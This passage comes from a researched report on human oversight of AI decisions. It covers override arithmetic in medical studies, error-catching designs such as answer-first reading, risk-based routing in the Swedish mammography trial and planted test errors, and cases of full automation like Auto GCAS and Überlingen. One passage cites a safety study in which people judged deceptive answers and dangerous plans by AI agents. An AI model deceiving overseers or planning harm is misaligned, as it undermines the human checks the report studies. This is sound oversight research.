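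where each kind of override is a share of all cases. The pair beats the AI exactly when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones.

The same reasoning gives the condition for beating the person. The pair's answer differs from her first judgement only when she switches to the AI's answer, so

pair's accuracy − person's accuracy = correct switches − wrong switches

Synergy requires the pair to be more accurate than both the AI alone and the person alone. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the pair only has to beat the AI, because it will then also beat the person.

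Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven medical studies. In one, 12 radiologists judged knee scans with a simulated AI, meaning that the researchers decided what advice it gave. In another, 21 endoscopists used a real AI product to classify growths in the bowel.

| | Knee scans | Colorectal growths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct overrides | 202 | 954 |
| Wrong overrides | 238 | 251 |
| Correct switches | 46 | 827 |
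| Wrong switches | 21 | 540 |
| Person and AI both wrong, final answer right | 1 | 245 |
| Person and AI both right, final answer wrong | 11 | 173 |
| All judgements | 1,548 | 10,580 |
| Accuracy of the person alone | 76% | 77% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy of the two together | 77% | 80% |

The radiologists made 36 more wrong overrides than correct ones, so they did 2.3 percentage points worse than the AI alone. They still did slightly better than without it, because their correct switches outnumbered their wrong ones. The endoscopists met both conditions, with 703 more correct overrides than wrong ones and 287 more correct switches.

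### When people reject an answer they share with the AI

The assumption about agreement is not quite true. In 11 cases, a radiologist and the AI both had the right answer and the radiologist then changed it. In one case, both were wrong and the radiologist ended up right. These cases add a net loss of ten answers, which brings the total loss to 46, or the full three points by which the pair fell short of the AI. For the endoscopists, such cases add a net gain of 72 answers (245 − 173), which raises the advantage over the AI from 6.6 points to 7.3. Campagner and colleagues prove that the conditions for synergy still hold in general if both sums include these cases.

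In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), endoscopists first judged 504 video clips without the AI's diagnosis, then judged the same clips with it at least two weeks later. This design may explain why they abandoned answers the AI supported in 173 cases. People who look at a difficult clip twice may judge it differently even if nobody advises them, so some of the "overrides" and "switches" probably reflect a fresh look rather than a response to the AI. Practice could also explain part of the improvement over the first session, since no group judged the clips twice without help.

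Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a pair can also reach an answer neither member first proposed when a question has more than two possible answers. A quiz experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) seems to provide an example. Teams of people and AIs answered 81.7% of the questions correctly, while people alone answered little more than a third and a randomly chosen AI little more than half. Always picking the best AI on the team for each question would have got about three-quarters right, so the teams must sometimes have found answers that their AIs had not given. This is also an exception to the rule that weaker people drag down a stronger AI, although these teams could consult more than one AI.

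### Did the endoscopists really beat their AI?

The AI in the colorectal study updated its diagnosis as the video played, and sometimes gave none. Its score of 73% treats a clip as an AI error whenever an endoscopist found the AI's diagnosis uncertain or did not notice one. Such clips make up about half of the errors counted against it. If an endoscopist reached the right diagnosis on one of these clips, the table counts her as having correctly overruled the AI, even though she had no wrong diagnosis to overrule.

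A hospital that wants to compare the pair with full automation needs to know how the AI would perform without a person to interpret its output. Reverberi and colleagues also used a program to interpret the output. The AI was then right on 79.3% of clips, still counting undecided ones as errors, which cuts the pair's lead from seven points to one. It was right on 84.5% of the clips where it reached a diagnosis. If the AI and the endoscopists had to guess on the clips they left undecided, and guessed right half the time, the AI would score about 82% and the pair about 81%.

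The study is therefore weak evidence that the endoscopists beat the AI, but reasonable evidence that the AI helped them. The difference depends on what an automated clinic would do with undecided cases. If it would send them to a doctor, she makes a real contribution but needs to see only a small share of the clips.

### Which objections survive

The counts also show how well people distinguish their correct objections from their mistaken ones, where an objection is a first judgement that differs from the AI's. The radiologists kept 202 of their 223 correct objections in their final answers (91%), but also 238 of their 284 mistaken ones (84%). The endoscopists kept 954 of their 1,494 correct objections (64%), but only 251 of their 1,078 mistaken ones (23%).

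The radiologists gave up fewer correct objections than the endoscopists did. They fell behind their AI because they defended their mistakes almost as firmly. The same calculation for all seven studies shows how common this was:

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Correct objections that survived | Mistaken objections that survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
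| Heart recordings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |
| Colorectal growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures at the top of the table to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts do not fit that explanation well. In all four studies, when people were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer at least 84% of the time. Ignoring good advice was the larger problem. This is the opposite of the automation bias found in many of the experiments on wrong advice, and the procedure may partly explain it. Everyone in these studies answered before seeing the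 AI's answer, and people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have committed to.

A little algebra connects these percentages to relative ability. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI wrong, and *b* the share in which the AI is right and the person wrong. Let *p* be the share of her correct objections that survive, and *q* the share of her mistaken ones. The pair makes correct overrides in *p* × *a* of all cases and wrong overrides in *q* × *b*, so, leaving aside the rare cases that break the agreement assumption, it beats the AI when

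p / q > b / a

The left side measures how well she tells her good objections from her bad ones. The right side is greater than 1 whenever the AI is more accurate than she is. If she can't tell them apart, she keeps both kinds of objection equally often and the left side is 1, so she can improve on the AI only if she was already more accurate than it. For the radiologists, *b*/*a* was 1.27 and *p*/*q* was only 1.08. For the endoscopists, *b*/*a* was 0.72 and *p*/*q* was 2.74.

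This gives a reason for the pattern in the meta-analysis. It also fits the seven studies. The pair achieved synergy in all three studies where people were more accurate than the AI, and in none of the four where they were less accurate. But only the studies of spinal X-rays and colorectal growths used real AI systems, and a simulated AI's errors may be easier or harder to recognise than a real one's.

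### How people know when to yield

The endoscopists seem to have judged when to trust the AI by how steady its diagnosis was on the screen. The diagnosis sometimes flickered between answers or disappeared, and they took this as a sign of uncertainty. Reverberi and colleagues asked them how confident the AI seemed. The AI was right 67% of the time when they thought it very unsure and 91% of the time when they thought it very sure. When their diagnosis in the first session had differed from the AI's, they adopted its diagnosis in 28% of cases where it seemed very unsure and 89% where it seemed very sure.

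To know when to overrule an AI, a doctor needs some sign of which cases it is likely to get wrong, either from the AI or from her own knowledge of the patient. If she knows only that it is right 85% of the time overall, she has the same reason to follow it in every case.

In ordinary clinical work, doctors often cannot tell afterwards which of their overrides were right. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The share of AI-reported clots they rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

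They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Either way, a pair that rarely overrules the AI can hardly do much better or worse than the AI alone, because nearly all of the difference comes from overrides. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, radiologists and the AI agreed that 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot. This suggests that some of these overrides were mistakes, but treatment may have cleared some of the clots.

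### As the AI improves

The formula shows why synergy becomes harder to achieve as AI improves. Take a person who is right 90% of the time and assume that her errors are unrelated to the AI's:

| Accuracy of the AI | Person right, AI wrong (*a*) | AI right, person wrong (*b*) | *b*/*a* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 18% | 8% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 9% | 9% | 1 |
| 99% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 11 |

With the weakest AI, she improves the result even if she keeps correct and mistaken objections equally often. To improve it with the strongest, she would have to keep correct objections more than 11 times as often as mistaken ones, so even if she kept every correct objection, she could keep no more than about 9% of the mistaken ones. Her errors probably also overlap with the AI's, which makes *a* even smaller.

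Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured *a* directly in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave more than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, questions that involved finding facts, understanding long texts and detecting deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and a majority vote of the people on 49.9%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which implies a *b*/*a* of about 3. Choosing between the two answers based on each side's confidence raised accuracy by just 0.4 points, to 69.3%. The AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence did little to show when to ask a person.

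The prospects for combining people and AI look better on some AI safety tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, in tasks that included spotting deceptive answers and dangerous plans by AI agents. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Only the panel was right on 12.7%, and only the AI on 15.5%. Always choosing the right answer when either the panel or the AI gave it would have scored 78.0%.

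Adding people could also improve an AI's accuracy more than adding a second AI could. On the test items, always choosing the better answer from Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% for always choosing the better answer from one of these models and the people. The two AIs made the same mistakes as each other more often than either made the same mistakes as the people.

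But none of the methods Shi and colleagues tried came close to this ceiling. They tested many rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer in 260 set-ups. Even the best rule for each set-up, chosen with hindsight, scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. Showing people the AI's suggestions made their judgements less useful as a check. Unaided panels were right on about 36% of the items the AI got wrong. With two forms of AI assistance, this fell to 21% and 22%, although their accuracy rose on items the AI got right.

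These figures probably overstate what people could add on an average task, because the researchers chose tasks on which an AI scored below 70%. They may understate what experts could add, since most participants had no special training in the subjects. In a field where AI is nearly always right, even a perfect partner could raise accuracy only slightly.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that when a person's errors are too closely correlated with the AI's, no rule based only on their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. They are right that correlated errors limit what a team can gain, but their simple formula for the limit applies only when both the person and the AI are close to guessing, so a hospital with an accurate AI would learn more from counting how often its staff override the AI than from the formula.

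### Costly errors

These counts give every error the same weight. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may be worth including if she prevents rare disasters, even when the AI is more accurate on average. The condition for beating the AI then becomes

correct overrides × average harm prevented > wrong overrides × average harm caused

A pair can meet this condition even if it is less accurate than the AI alone. Including the cases that broke the agreement assumption, the radiologists in the knee study corrected 203 of the AI's errors and introduced 249 of their own. Total harm would have been the same as with the AI alone if the errors they corrected were on average 23% more harmful than the ones they introduced. Nobody measured the harm, so it is unknown whether they were.

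Experiments of this size usually can't show whether a human check prevents rare disasters. If an AI makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 cases, a study with 1,548 judgements has only about a 14% chance of containing even one, and an average accuracy score can neither support nor refute the claim that a human check would prevent such errors. That claim also depends on people noticing the errors, and research on rare targets gives reason to doubt that they will. Anyone who defends a human check on these grounds should therefore test it with planted examples of the disasters it is supposed to prevent.

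### An AI that changes

Most experiments also test an AI whose accuracy stays the same. Suppose that a person is right 80% of the time, makes errors unrelated to the AI's, and stands by half of her objections to the AI's answers, whether or not they are correct. While the AI is 95% accurate, the pair scores 87.5%, which is 7.5 points worse than the AI alone. If new equipment reduces the AI's accuracy to 70%, the pair scores 75%, which is five points better than the AI alone.

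A study would suggest keeping her only if it was run during the AI's bad period. She would improve the average only if the AI were in its bad state more than 60% of the time. She would help much more if she noticed when the AI got worse and then trusted her own judgment more, but few of the physicians who judged heart sounds with a failing AI noticed the change. Xu and colleagues consider it an open question when human input keeps oversight reliable as conditions change.

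### Questions without an agreed answer

Every calculation here requires a known right answer. A laboratory test can supply one for a growth in the bowel. But if a hospital has one intensive-care bed for two patients, doctors may agree on each patient's chances and still disagree about whether to favour the younger patient or the one who has waited longer. In that case, no laboratory test can show which overrides of the AI were correct.

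Researchers tend to leave out value judgements on which people disagree, because they cannot score the answers. Shi and colleagues, for instance, accepted only tasks for which at least 90% of the reference answers were reliable. The finding that pairs usually do worse than a stronger AI therefore applies to questions of fact, and to value judgements only where people agree on the answer. A hospital could reasonably let an AI estimate each patient's chance of survival and still leave the choice between patients to people.

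## Which ways of dividing and checking the work catch more errors?

An organisation that wants people to catch an AI's errors can change when they see its output, which cases reach them, or what they learn afterwards. The best field evidence comes from breast screening, where programmes have used AI to decide how many radiologists read each film and to check their readings. Airports routinely plant artificial threats among real luggage, mainly to measure how many their staff detect. Researchers have tested the other designs below only on written cases, online tasks or simulators, so they are less certain to work in daily practice.

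### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest form of cognitive forcing requires people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. If the two answers differ, the person has a reason to look again.

In August 2026, Xuhai Xu and colleagues published an experiment in which nearly 800 people, including members of the public and primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, people deferred to the AI more if they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Even physicians did this, especially when a written explanation came first.

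Less deference to the AI does not always mean fewer errors. In the heart-sound experiment, people who answered first were no more accurate overall than those who saw the AI's verdict first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians and written cases. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps.

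These results are compatible if deferring to the AI helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. The AI in Everett's trial scored 87% alone, so physicians usually gained by following it. Answering first protects people against a faulty AI but may reduce the benefit of a good one. People may also defend a mistaken answer more firmly once they have committed to it, as the seven medical studies suggested.

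The procedure also takes time and discipline. Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 723 seconds when physicians answered first and followed the instructions. Six of the 43 physicians in the answer-first group did not always follow them, and some gave the AI the case without their own answer. A clinic could prevent this with software that withholds the AI's analysis until the physician has recorded an answer.

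### Discussing the disagreement

Everett's trial also tested a structured discussion between physician and AI. After both had analysed a case, the GPT-4-based system listed where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis and invited the physician to ask questions.

Physicians who used conventional reference sources scored 75%, seven to ten points lower than those who discussed the cases with the AI. An earlier trial that used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot found no significant gain. Among physicians who answered before consulting the AI, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the consultation and fell in 12.

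The discussion may account for only part of the improvement. The 75% comes from the answer-first group's initial answers, so some of that group's gain could come from looking at the case a second time. The trial also had no comparison group that used an ordinary chatbot. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the trial is evidence of augmentation but not of synergy.

Everett and colleagues also checked transcripts from a sample of 58 cases to see how often the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, but in only 3% when the AI had. The AI apparently drew on the physician's answers, which it received with the case. A second opinion that draws on the first is a weaker check because both are more likely to contain the same mistake. Developers could avoid this by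 having the AI complete its analysis before it receives the physician's.

At more than ten minutes a case, a discussion of this kind suits a difficult diagnosis better than a long queue of mammograms.

### Explanations and feedback

An AI can give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, so explanations don't always help people judge whether it is right. In Xu's experiment, AI explanations improved the accuracy of members of the public by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explained advice raises average accuracy as long as the AI is right in more than about 62% of cases (21 / (13 + 21)). A fairly accurate AI could therefore improve the average while making its own errors harder to catch. Experienced physicians could compare the explanation with what they already knew, and their accuracy held steady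 when the AI was wrong.

People without that knowledge might gain some of it if they learned the right answer after each case, because over time they could notice which kinds of explanation tend to accompany the AI's errors. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for this effect in the 370 results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected for their 2024 review. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition in which participants learned the right answers.

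| Results with AI explanations | Number of results | Average synergy (g) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both, the combination did better on average than either alone, although the interval for the difference includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

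These comparisons are between studies, and none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The studies that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways that helped people. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time allowing for another characteristic of the studies, and the direction of the effect did not change. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly, and until then the effect remains a promising hypothesis.

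Feedback is also harder to provide in practice than in an experiment. A laboratory can report on a bowel growth within days, but a cancer missed at screening may not be discovered for two years. By then the radiologist has read thousands of other films, and the clinic may have replaced the software.

### Warning about a particular answer

A warning can flag a doubtful answer before anyone knows whether it is correct. General reminders to verify did not reliably help Skitka's students, but warnings about individual answers have worked better.

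In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had received AI training. Each could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six written cases, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light.

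The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). All the physicians had received training, so the warnings seem to help even people who already know that AI can be wrong. The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light and how much from the benchmark figure.

Each light was based on the average of ratings by three AI models from different families. Using other models to help physicians find errors is sensible, but it probably worked unusually well here. The researchers had inserted the errors on purpose, so the three models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When an AI makes a mistake by itself, other models are more likely to make it too. They might then give the wrong answer a green light, and the physician would have less reason to check it than if she had seen no light.

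### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Instead of asking people to check everything, an organisation can let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and send the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out where to draw the line. Suppose an AI estimates that a statement has probability x of being true. If its estimates are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the statements it rates at 80% really are true, then following it gives the right answer with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees the estimate gives the right answer. The organisation should automate the case when

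max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

To measure V(x), the researchers had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each, with the help of estimates from GPT-4o. Participants could search the internet and earned more for accurate answers. The curve fitted to their answers gives these values:

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Right if the AI decides | Right if a person who sees the estimate decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
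| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People improved on the AI's results when its confidence was low and made them worse when its confidence was high, partly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's confidence was highest than when it was lowest.

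The best rule automated every statement that the AI rated below 33% or above 69%. The researchers predicted that it would be 75.1% accurate, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 73.5% for people who saw the AI's estimate on every statement. When they tried five policies in a second experiment, the results were within 1.6 points of their predictions.

Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements added almost nothing to the predicted accuracy, which was 74.8% without it. Agarwal and other colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about radiologists in 2023. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) recommends assigning each case either to a person or to the AI, and only rarely to a person assisted by AI, unless radiologists can learn to use its predictions better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also found that people checking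 facts were more accurate than a model when the model's confidence was low, and less accurate when it was high.

The advantage shrinks as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best rule would still send a substantial share of statements to people but would be barely more accurate than full automation.

### The Swedish screening trial

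The MASAI trial in Sweden used an AI's risk scores to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the trial's AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That makes 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a reduction of about 45%, which is close to the 44% reduction in reading work reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

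*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. It counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table also includes the detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

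| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore met its goal of showing that the AI-supported method was no more than 20% worse, but it did not show that the method reduces interval cancers.

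Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. All of them count as successes when the measure is the share of cancers that screening found. However, most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel takes this as a sign of real benefit.

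Studies in other countries found similar results, although they did not assign women at random. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after the national programme introduced AI, and reading work fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 5.7 per 1,000 without AI and 6.7 with it.

This is the strongest field evidence for any of these designs, but it does not support removing people from the low-risk cases, because every film in the Swedish trial was read by at least one radiologist. The trial also does not show how much of the benefit came from assigning readers by risk and how much came from the marks on the films.

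### When the AI is confidently wrong

Sending only uncertain cases to people does not catch errors that the AI makes with high confidence. If an AI decides 9,000 cases by itself and is wrong in 1% of them, 90 errors take effect without human review. Adding reviewers for the uncertain cases would not catch any of the 90, because the AI's own confidence determines which cases people review.

An AI's confidence can be least informative when people most need it. In the quiz matches described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AIs' stated confidence was little better than chance as a guide when people and AI disagreed. Mammography software has a similar weakness. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the software used in the Swedish trial on mammograms from Norway. The software gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening,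 but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5%, but the second was almost unchanged at 44.5%.

Some interval cancers are not yet visible at screening, so a low score is not always an error. But under the Swedish rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had one reader instead of two, and they would have had no human reader if the clinic had automated the low scores.

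An AI's confident answers can also become less accurate over time. If new X-ray equipment raises the AI's error rate on confident cases from 1% to 5% while its scores stay the same, unseen errors rise from 90 to 450. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate an AI when conditions change slowly, but this requires cases with known answers.

Experts therefore need to check a random sample of the confident cases too. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes rules that automate as much work as possible while limiting the error rate among answers released without review, and calculates how much expert checking this takes. In a simple version of the calculation, an expert can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of released answers are wrong if she checks about 300 of them at random and finds no errors. For a limit of 0.1%, she must check about 3,000,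 and with either limit she must start again after a change of equipment.

### Letting the machine check the person

The person can also do the work herself and have software check for what she missed. She then has no finished verdict that she could approve without reading, and she keeps practising the skill. The software also doesn't get tired after thousands of normal films.

In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) asked 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments to look for collapsed lungs on 20 chest X-rays. After answering, they saw the same image with the AI software's annotation and decided whether to order a CT scan, a more detailed kind of X-ray. In the subtle cases, the reported share of collapsed lungs that doctors caught rose from 54.8% to 85.0%.

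Those two figures exaggerate the improvement. The first leaves out doctors who were unsure and already wanted a scan, while the second includes them if they ordered one. The 339 readings in which a doctor had ruled out a subtle collapse are more informative. In 211 of them (62%), the doctor ordered a scan after seeing the annotation, so the software led to a correction in about 18% of all readings of subtle cases. In the other 128, the doctor did not order a scan even though the software had marked the collapse.

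Cırıl and colleagues used only images that the software had judged correctly, so the experiment does not show how doctors respond to false alarms. The doctors also made their decisions in an online survey, with no real patients.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not influence what they noticed. If the AI's risk score was above a set limit, the case went to a meeting where radiologists discussed doubtful mammograms, even if neither reader had selected it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading.

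The drawback is that people do as much work as before and must also deal with the software's alarms. Suppose two readers miss one cancer in every 1,000 women and the software flags 3% of healthy women. People at the meeting would then have to consider about 30 healthy women for each missed cancer they could find. Readers may also become less careful if they know software will check their work, just as people sometimes make less effort in a group.

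### Planting known errors

An organisation can't learn from any of these designs how many errors its reviewers miss. Airports can find out by using X-ray machines that insert a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the picture of a real bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe how screeners get a message when they detect a planted image, when they don't respond to one in time, or when they raise an alarm and the machine has not planted anything.

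Because the airport knows where every planted threat is, it can calculate the share that each screener detects and learn when attention fades. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study using planted threats at real checkpoints, which found that detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. European rules allow screeners to inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

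A company could do the same with an AI by planting wrong outputs among those its reviewers check. If a reviewer sees 1,000 outputs a week and 2% are planted errors, she sees 100 planted errors in five weeks. If she catches 80, her true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 71% and 87%. Planting errors also makes errors less rare. If the AI errs in one output out of 1,000, she now sees about 21 errors a week instead of one, and she learns immediately when she has missed a planted one. Research on rare targets suggests that this should help her find real errors too, but airports can hardly confirm it because they see too few real bombs to measure how many their staff miss.

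Reviewers spend some of their time on planted errors, and the company must withdraw any they miss before someone acts on them. The measurement also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, so a reviewer who catches every planted dosage mistake may still overlook a failure that nobody foresaw.

### Giving the task back for a while

A designer can also restore people's attention by returning the task to them from time to time. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 with a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. In three 30-minute sessions, an automated routine managed the engines while participants handled the other tasks.

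During the first 40 minutes, all groups detected few of the routine's failures. One group then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. When the routine took over again, both groups detected significantly more of its failures than participants whose task had stayed automated throughout.

The experiment does not show why this worked. Participants may have understood the engines better after running them, or the change may have broken a habit of not looking. The experiment used a simulator and lasted 90 minutes, so it is unclear how often people would need to take over in a job that lasts for years.

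Returning a task to a person can lower accuracy if the AI does it better. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases and a clinician in 80%, and she takes back one case in ten. Average accuracy falls by 1.5 points (10% × 15 points). To make up for this, she would have to catch an extra third of the AI's errors in the remaining cases (90% × 5% × 1/3 = 1.5%). A clinic can avoid much of the loss by having the AI check the returned cases after she has decided, so that she still gets the practice and patients still benefit from the software.

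### What the organisation must supply

All these designs depend on conditions that reviewers cannot create themselves. Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation has to set up oversight deliberately, by assigning people to it, training them, giving them enough time and making clear who is responsible for what. In their example of a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in the brain, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, safety officers watch for a decline in the AI's performance, and the radiologists who use the AI have a way to reach the senior radiologist.

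Time is the easiest of these to lose. The Swedish trial reduced reading work by 44%, and a hospital could use some of the freed time to study difficult films or check a random sample of low-risk ones. If it instead cuts staff in proportion, the remaining radiologists will have no more time per film than before.

Reviewers also need information that a single case can't provide, such as how often the AI has recently been right on similar cases and what happened to the patients for whom they overruled it. The hospital has to collect this information and pass it on, since patients often receive their final diagnosis elsewhere.

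Finally, reviewers need the authority to stop the process without being penalised for using it. Even a good reviewer will often stop it unnecessarily. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that she catches eight of them but also stops 5% of the correct ones. She will make eight justified stops and about 50 unnecessary ones, so roughly 86% of her stops will look like mistakes. If her manager counts these against her, she can improve her record by letting more outputs through. Planting known errors among the outputs allows a fairer assessment, because her manager can also count the errors she misses.

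## When is full automation safer, and what corrects its errors?

Even a well-supported reviewer needs time to think and something to add to the machine's output. If she lacks either, it may be safer to leave individual decisions to the machine, provided someone can find and correct its errors by other means.

### Too little time to react

The leading cause of death among F-16 pilots is crashing an undamaged aircraft into the ground, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, which describes a system that automatically avoids such crashes. This can happen when a pilot blacks out from a high-speed manoeuvre, becomes disoriented or concentrates on a target for too long.

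The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. It acts only after a pilot flying low on purpose would normally have turned away, so it rarely interferes unnecessarily.

Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, describes how the system saved a student pilot who had lost control of his aircraft. The aircraft was in a dive that could have taken it from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds. The system took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots.

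The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's count has reached 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. These are the developers' own figures, and nobody has run a trial comparing flights with and without the system. But an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly crash without it.

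Defence Blog notes that a conscious pilot can override the system, so strictly speaking he is on the loop. But the benefit does not depend on him, and a system that waited for approval would be useless to the pilots who need it most.

### The Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which warns crews when another aircraft comes too close. The units on the two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

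On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. At almost the same time, a Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), he repeated the instruction 14 seconds later and the crew complied. The Boeing's crew were obeying TCAS, so both aircraft descended, and 31 seconds later they collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

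MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes German accident investigators' conclusion that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The two manoeuvres TCAS ordered were safe only if both crews followed them. The controller could not see these orders, so a crew with good reasons to trust the controller could still cause a collision by departing from its TCAS manoeuvre.

The accident is weaker evidence about human judgement in general, because the crew had no clear rule to follow. A guide for pilots described TCAS as a back-up to the controller. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators mainly criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, but also found the international rules ambiguous. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS precedence over controllers.

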